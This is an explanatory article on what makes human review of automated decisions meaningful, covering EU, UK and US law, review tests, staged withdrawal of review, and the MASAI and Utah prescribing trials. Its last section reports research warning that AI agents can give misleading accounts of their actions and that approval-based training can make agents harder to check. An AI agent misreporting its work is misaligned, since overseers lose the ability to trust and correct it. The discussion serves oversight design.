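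In *Case C-634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a lender to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign every refusal. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method in broad terms and withheld the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

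The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the agency would owe applicants no explanation, and the bank would not have the information to give one.

The judgment leaves open how much reliance is too much. The lender could argue that the score does not determine the decisions its underwriters review, because they overturn about 190 of the 1,000 predictions they review each month. It could not argue this about the 9,000 files that nobody reads.

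### The Uber decisions

A Dutch court and the Dutch data protection regulator have both ruled against Uber over its automated treatment of drivers. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that this work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes that the judges therefore treated the decisions as solely automated and overturned the lower court on this point. In effect, the ruling requires an organisation to prove that its human review is more than a formality.

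In August 2026, the regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber's software suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention". The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

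The regulator found no review at all, so the fine shows how expensive full automation can be but gives little guidance on how thorough a review must be, for which the 2023 judgment is more useful. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) adds that the regulator found a separate breach because Uber had not told drivers that software was making these decisions. Uber is appealing and maintains that people now take part in them.

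Article 22 could still change. In 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations automate a decision needed for a contract even where a person could have made it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital rights groups, reports that member states had removed the Commission's changes to Article 22 from an early draft. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' common position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

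### The United Kingdom's looser rule and stricter definition

Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three grounds that EU law requires. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain restricted. When organisations automate a significant decision, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires them to tell people about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

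Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this definition must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Under Article 22D, a minister can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, sets out its interpretation in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to alter the decision. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. Designing the software or entering the data does not count as involvement. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions remain solely automated.

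The ICO found that many employers had misjudged their hiring systems. Most described their software as support for a manager's decision, but the evidence often suggested that managers were unlikely to read low-scoring candidates' answers. In one example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager examines candidates marked "green" but only glances at those marked "red" before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had been trained to review every score and clicked the button to reject the candidates.

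Under this interpretation, the lender's applicants fall into two legal groups. Underwriters take part in 1,000 decisions a month, and the other 9,000 are solely automated, even if auditors later examine 300 of them. The lender could avoid the rules by having underwriters read every file, but that would take about 42 underwriters and, in the earlier example, leave 312 errors instead of 240. The lender would do better to automate the 9,000 decisions openly and provide the safeguards.

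Reviewing refusals on request may take little staff time. If 2,000 of the 9,000 decisions are refusals and one in 20 of those applicants asks for a review, the lender will have 100 extra reviews a month. At 30 minutes each, these would take 50 hours, less than half of one underwriter's month. The lender must respond within one month, or three in complex cases. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) also advises organisations to monitor the results, because if reviewers regularly change contested decisions, the system may have a fault.

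The ICO's guidance is still a draft. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a later code will carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

### Medical decisions in US states

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states regulate how health insurers use software. California's Senate Bill 1120 applies when an insurer uses AI, an algorithm or another software tool to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

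The law restricts only decisions against the patient, so an insurer can still approve care automatically. It also specifies more clearly than the European laws what a reviewer must read. ProPublica reported an average review time of 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna, a figure the company disputes. A doctor could not read a medical history in that time.

Other states chose different wording, and the differences matter:

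| State | In force since | Rule for denials |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision, even in part |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for the decision |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review the denial personally and use independent judgement |

Nebraska's wording could allow a doctor to sign whatever the software proposes, since an insurer could cite the signature as a second basis for the decision. Arizona's rule addresses that problem directly. The state laws share one large gap, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

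California will also apply a broader test from 1 January 2027, when its privacy regulations begin to govern businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Much of lenders' data is exempt because a federal financial privacy law already covers it.

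### A practical test for a loan review

These laws and rulings suggest five things for an organisation to check: the reviewer's competence, information, time and power to change the result, and proof that the reviewer uses that power. The table applies them to two lenders that both tell applicants a person reviews every refusal:

| | Likely to pass | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | An underwriter trained on the model's known faults, such as missed agency pay | A call-centre employee with no training in lending |
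| Information | The application, the bank statements and the reasons for the score | The score and a red warning |
| Time | About 30 minutes, and longer for difficult files | 400 refusals in a seven-hour day, or about a minute each |
| Power | Can approve the loan alone, before the letter goes out | Needs a manager's permission to approve, but not to refuse |
| Proof | Notes on the evidence, override counts and results on seeded cases | A log of clicks, with four changes in 8,000 refusals |

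At the first lender, the underwriter finds the nurse's missing income in her bank statements and approves the loan. At the second, an employee sees a red warning and confirms the refusal. A regulator would probably treat that refusal as solely automated. If so, the second lender has also failed to give the nurse the information and safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions, because it told her that a person decided.

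No law sets a minimum time for a review, but a reviewer who is required to consider the relevant data must have enough time to read it.

Proof is the hardest of the five to judge. Hennis suggests that reviewers should override the software often enough to show that they can. But if only 1 percent of predictions are wrong, a careful underwriter will change very few, and a target for overrides would encourage mistakes. Seeded cases, in which the prediction is deliberately wrong, are better evidence. An underwriter who corrects 14 of 20 such predictions is using the power to disagree, even if they rarely override real ones.

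A review can pass this test without making decisions more accurate, and none of these laws requires an organisation to measure how often its reviewers catch wrong predictions or override correct ones.

### Whether the duty does more harm than good

Ben Green made the best-known case against such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people cannot, the policies make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed system by citing a safeguard that does not work. The agency can then blame any harm on the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green would instead have institutions, before adopting an algorithm, justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

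Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to the language of oversight. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without showing what the person does. They argue that the loop metaphor suits control systems, where an operator's instructions return to the machine, but not most decision systems, where they do not. Readers can ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports a claim of oversight. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how common the practice is.

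Wilson and colleagues also point out that the GDPR can reward humanwashing, because Article 22 no longer applies to a decision once a person takes part in it. The Amsterdam judgment shows that courts can examine whether a review was more than a token one. But someone has to bring a case first, and the Dutch regulator did not fine Uber until four years after the period in question ended.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) share much of this diagnosis but would improve the rules. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the person's role, such as correcting errors, explaining a decision, respecting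 the dignity of the person affected or slowing the process down. Each role needs different arrangements, so an underwriter who corrects errors needs bank statements, while one who explains a refusal needs time to talk to the applicant.

They also propose regulating the whole system of people, software and organisation, as governments already do for railways and nuclear reactors. For lenders, such a law might cover staffing levels and screen design as well as the reviewer's qualifications. They cited the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act explicitly requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, but it still leaves deployers to decide what the overseers should achieve.

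Defenders of the duty reply that its failures are a reason to make it demanding. In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to be able to override them, and that human oversight should cost a little at first and save a great deal later. McClune gives no measurements of that saving. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, argues for keeping human experts and using machines to support them.

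The law puts less blame on individual reviewers than Green's argument might suggest. Article 22 places the duty on the organisation that decides, and Article 26 places it on the deployer, so neither makes the individual reviewer answerable for a badly designed process. A manager can still discipline the underwriter, and the public may blame whoever signed the letter. Clinicians are more exposed under laws like California's, which make the decision theirs.

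Some defenders also value human review for reasons other than accuracy. A person who loses a home or a livelihood may reasonably want someone to listen, answer questions and take responsibility, even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for letting the nurse put her case to an underwriter, but a weaker one for routine review of applicants who never speak to the underwriter and may not know one exists.

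## Deciding when to reduce or end expert review

After a model has worked well for a year, managers will ask whether they still need to pay experts to check it. Sometimes the law requires expert review, as in California, where only a clinician may deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Otherwise the answer depends on how many errors the experts still prevent, and on whether anyone would notice if the model got worse after they left.

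### Whether review may be temporary

The Institute's earlier text allowed a team to keep human review for only a limited time. Monitaur objected that an evolving model should always have a person in the loop, because models degrade and environments change. A lender that ended underwriter review after a good year might not notice if a recession made its scores unreliable the next year.

Keeping a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. They scored 74 percent without the language model GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians used GPT-4 as an aid rather than reviewing its finished answers, and written cases are tidier than real ones. Still, the result shows that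 experts can fail to use a better answer that is available to them.

Monitaur gives a good reason to keep looking for errors indefinitely, but auditing a sample of decisions can do this without the risk that reviewers will change correct decisions to wrong ones. Audits can't stop an error before it reaches the applicant, so case review should continue where mistakes are hard to undo and experts still correct more errors than they introduce. Elsewhere, case review can end as long as the audits continue.

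### Counting what reviewers still prevent

Review changes the outcome only when an underwriter overrides the model, so a lender can measure what review adds by asking a second expert to judge the overrides. In the earlier example, underwriters made 190 overrides a month, of which 175 were right and 15 wrong. Ending review would save $30,000 of their time a month but add a net 160 errors, which would cost $320,000.

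Suppose retraining cuts the errors in those 1,000 files from 250 to 30. The underwriters now correct 21 errors and introduce about 19, for a net reduction of about two errors a month. That reduction is worth less than $4,000 and the review still costs $30,000, so on these figures the lender should end the review.

Before it stops expert review, the lender should check what share of deliberately planted errors the underwriters catch. If they miss most of them, the lender should first fix the review process and then count again.

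### Withdrawing review in stages

A lender can reduce review in steps and make each one depend on evidence instead of a date:

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run: the model scores applications, but underwriters decide without seeing the scores | Independent experts find that the model does about as well as the underwriters, including for groups such as agency workers | A serious fault sends the model back to its engineers |
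| Full review: an underwriter checks every prediction before it takes effect | In the files due for release, the error rate is below the break-even point, even at the top of its plausible range | A new model version or data source returns to the silent run |
| Selected review: a routing rule sends some files to underwriters | For several months, correct overrides have been too few to pay for the reviews, though underwriters still catch seeded errors | An audit finds too many errors, or one group's error rate passes the break-even point |
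| Audit only: experts examine a random sample afterwards, and applicants can still appeal | None, because auditing does not end | A bad audit, a run of successful appeals, or a change in the economy or the law |

A review is worth its cost when the error rate is above the 4.9 percent break-even point calculated earlier. To estimate the error rate during full review, experts who have not seen the predictions should judge a sample of the files.

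A lender without enough underwriters for full review could begin with one type of loan. It could also keep different loans at different stages of review, for example by auditing small loans to existing customers while underwriters still read every large application from a new customer.

An organization can resume expert review only if it still has people who can do the work. A lender that dismisses its underwriters when it ends review will have nobody to read files if an audit goes badly, and any who stay may lose skill without practice. The lender should subtract the cost of keeping a few underwriters in practice from the savings of ending review.

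### Non-inferiority

To justify reducing expert review, an organisation has to show that results will not become much worse. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because small studies often miss real differences. In a non-inferiority trial, the organisation sets in advance the largest worsening it would accept. The new arrangement passes only if even the worst plausible result is within that limit.

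For rare errors, let *a* be the number under the new arrangement and *b* the number under the old one, and let *R* be the new error rate divided by the old. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true ratio runs approximately from

*R* × exp(−1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)) to *R* × exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)).

With a margin of 20 percent, the upper end must be below 1.20.

The margin has to be smaller than the benefit of the existing review, or the test is meaningless. The lender's review of selected files reduces errors from 400 to 240 a month. Ending review would raise errors by 67 percent, so with a margin of 70 percent the lender could call having no review "non-inferior".

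The margin should also reflect what the organisation gains. If ending review saves the lender $30,000 a month and an error costs $2,000, the saving covers the cost of 15 more errors, or 6 percent of 240. If each error also does $5,000 of harm to an applicant, the saving covers only four, and the margin falls below 2 percent.

A trial needs more data when the margin is smaller. If the two arrangements are equally good, a trial needs about 470 errors in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing at a margin of 20 percent, and about 4,600 at 6 percent. At 240 errors a month, a trial with the 6 percent margin would take more than three years. Judging overrides is more practical for a lender because it compares both outcomes on the same file.

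### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test of reduced review is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, and the trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed only one reader.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2 percent scored 10. The radiologists knew the score but were told to read the images before turning on the software's marks for suspicious areas. Examinations that the software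 failed to analyse went to standard double reading.

The researchers showed radiologists the score to make them more suspicious of high-risk examinations, so that they would miss fewer cancers, and less suspicious of low-risk ones, so that they would raise fewer false alarms.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Those results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published in January 2026. The table combines them with the earlier findings:

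| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 percent less reading, found more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms.

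The non-inferiority margin was 20 percent, which would have allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, and the formula above gives a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, the same as the published one. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the non-inferiority criterion.

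The trial passed narrowly. By the same formula, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the upper end of the confidence interval to 1.21. The university's announcement reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence that reducing the reading did not do much harm, but weak evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

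In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every examination, so the results support reducing review but not ending it. The software marked 655 examinations as extra-high risk, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of those women. Automatically recalling all of them would have called back about 400 more women.

Other hospitals have reason to be cautious about relying on this result. The trial used one company's software and one make of mammography machine, and most of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Sánchez adds that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

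A Spanish trial tested an AI strategy in which no radiologist read the low-risk examinations. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026) compared this strategy with standard double reading in the same 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8 percent, and the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. The extra recalls must have come from the examinations that radiologists still read with AI support, because the strategy classed all the others as normal. The standard reading, done in parallel, also protected the women in the trial, and a hospital that adopted the AI strategy alone would lose that protection.

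*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a similar comparison from the ScreenTrustCAD trial. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 0.93 to 1.04), which was non-inferior. However, AI was used alone only for the first reading, and two radiologists discussed the examinations it flagged before any woman was recalled.

### Systems that act without a clinician

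Some medical systems already give results that no specialist checks. Sánchez describes a 900-person trial of software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The software detected 87.2 percent of those with the condition and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. These results met targets the researchers had agreed with the FDA beforehand.

The software is used to decide on referrals, not treatment. A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, and a negative one means another screening in a year. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, the software will refer 87 of them and 84 people without it. The specialist can correct the false positives, though those patients will have had an unnecessary appointment. The 13 missed patients are a greater concern, since nobody will examine their eyes again until the next screening unless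 they notice symptoms.

#### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a 12-month pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct rules against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract.

The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the software covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. If it detects clinical uncertainty, it must refer the patient to a physician. Healthesystems notes that pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a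 physician.

Utah planned to withdraw review in three phases:

| Phase | Review by physicians |
|---|---|
| One: first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two: next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, soon after the software issues it |
| Three | A random sample |

Doctronic must demonstrate safety before moving to each new phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. The second phase is useful because physicians still see every case while the software acts alone, but a wrongly renewed prescription could harm a patient before the physician reads the file.

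Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The software referred the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, according to TechTarget. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about six or seven of every 100 requests. In the third phase, most such renewals would go through without a physician reviewing them.

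It is hard to know how many of those renewals were mistakes. The physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, although the state has begun an independent review. The physicians may have been too cautious in some cases and approved other renewals because the software recommended it. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic rated the disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. But even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2 percent.

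In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address what happens when the review ends.

In May the state's AI office proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. The proposal would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients taking certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each renewal, and any "yes" would send them to a physician. They would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The office also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms that says the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Deleting it matters more as physicians review fewer renewals, because no physician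 will share responsibility for a wrong renewal that none of them reviewed.

There was also a dispute over whether to require access to full medical records. The software relies mainly on a record of which drugs a patient has collected, which does not show recent test results. The office decided not to require full access. It argued that many existing renewals also happen without full records, since Utah's pharmacists can issue emergency refills from their own files and busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review. Current practice is a fair comparison for a non-inferiority test. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that a full record is most informative for long-term illness.

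### Agents that take hundreds of actions

The stages above assume that an expert can judge each prediction individually. That is harder with a software agent. Suppose the lender uses an agent to prepare loan files, and it performs 300 actions for each application, such as opening statements, copying figures, emailing employers and updating records. If an underwriter spent 20 seconds approving each action, one application would take 100 minutes, more than three times as long as an ordinary review.

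Small error rates also add up over many actions. If each action has a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 300 actions is 1 − 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or 78 percent. Many of those errors will be harmless, but the lender cannot assume that whole files are reliable just because individual actions are.

The lender could follow the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety and require approval only for consequential actions, such as sending a refusal, changing an applicant's recorded income or sharing data with another company. The agent could read documents and draft letters without approval. The lender could also deny the agent access to payments or to files unrelated to the application, which needs no case-by-case approval and so works even when reviewers are tired.

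A reviewer who approves the last step may not have checked the earlier ones. If the agent overlooks three of the nurse's four payers at step 12, the underwriter may see only a summary at step 300 that recommends refusal because of low income. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, and suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw logs of its actions. They also recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the reviewer examines all the changes together. After software had checked the arithmetic, an underwriter could compare all the income figures with the bank statements at once.

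#### Whether agents weaken their overseers

Frequent requests for approval cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in other ways too. People who mostly approve an agent's work lose skill and lose track of what the agent is doing. The person approving the actions is often also the person who wants the task finished, which is a reason to have somebody else approve the important ones.

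Mitchell and colleagues also describe a plausible feedback loop, though they present it as a risk and do not measure it in a working system. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, a tired overseer's approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version will be harder to check.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Their evidence that people are struggling now relies partly on users' own accounts, so it does not show whether the difficulty will last.

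Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are tools of this kind. But a log helps only reviewers who have the attention to read it, and a better interface doesn't shorten shifts or remove productivity targets. The earlier experiments support this reply, since explanations did little to help doctors reject bad advice.

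The most far-reaching objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can train agents to reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences may reward agreeable answers over correct ones. They also doubt that any agent could be perfect for users with conflicting needs.

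If reviewers are tired, an organisation should not necessarily ask them for more approvals, because approvals from tired people are unreliable. The lender could instead reduce review separately for each kind of action. Underwriters might approve every email to an employer at first, then review the emails in daily batches, and finally audit a sample. They would keep approving refusals individually as long as their corrections outweighed their mistakes.
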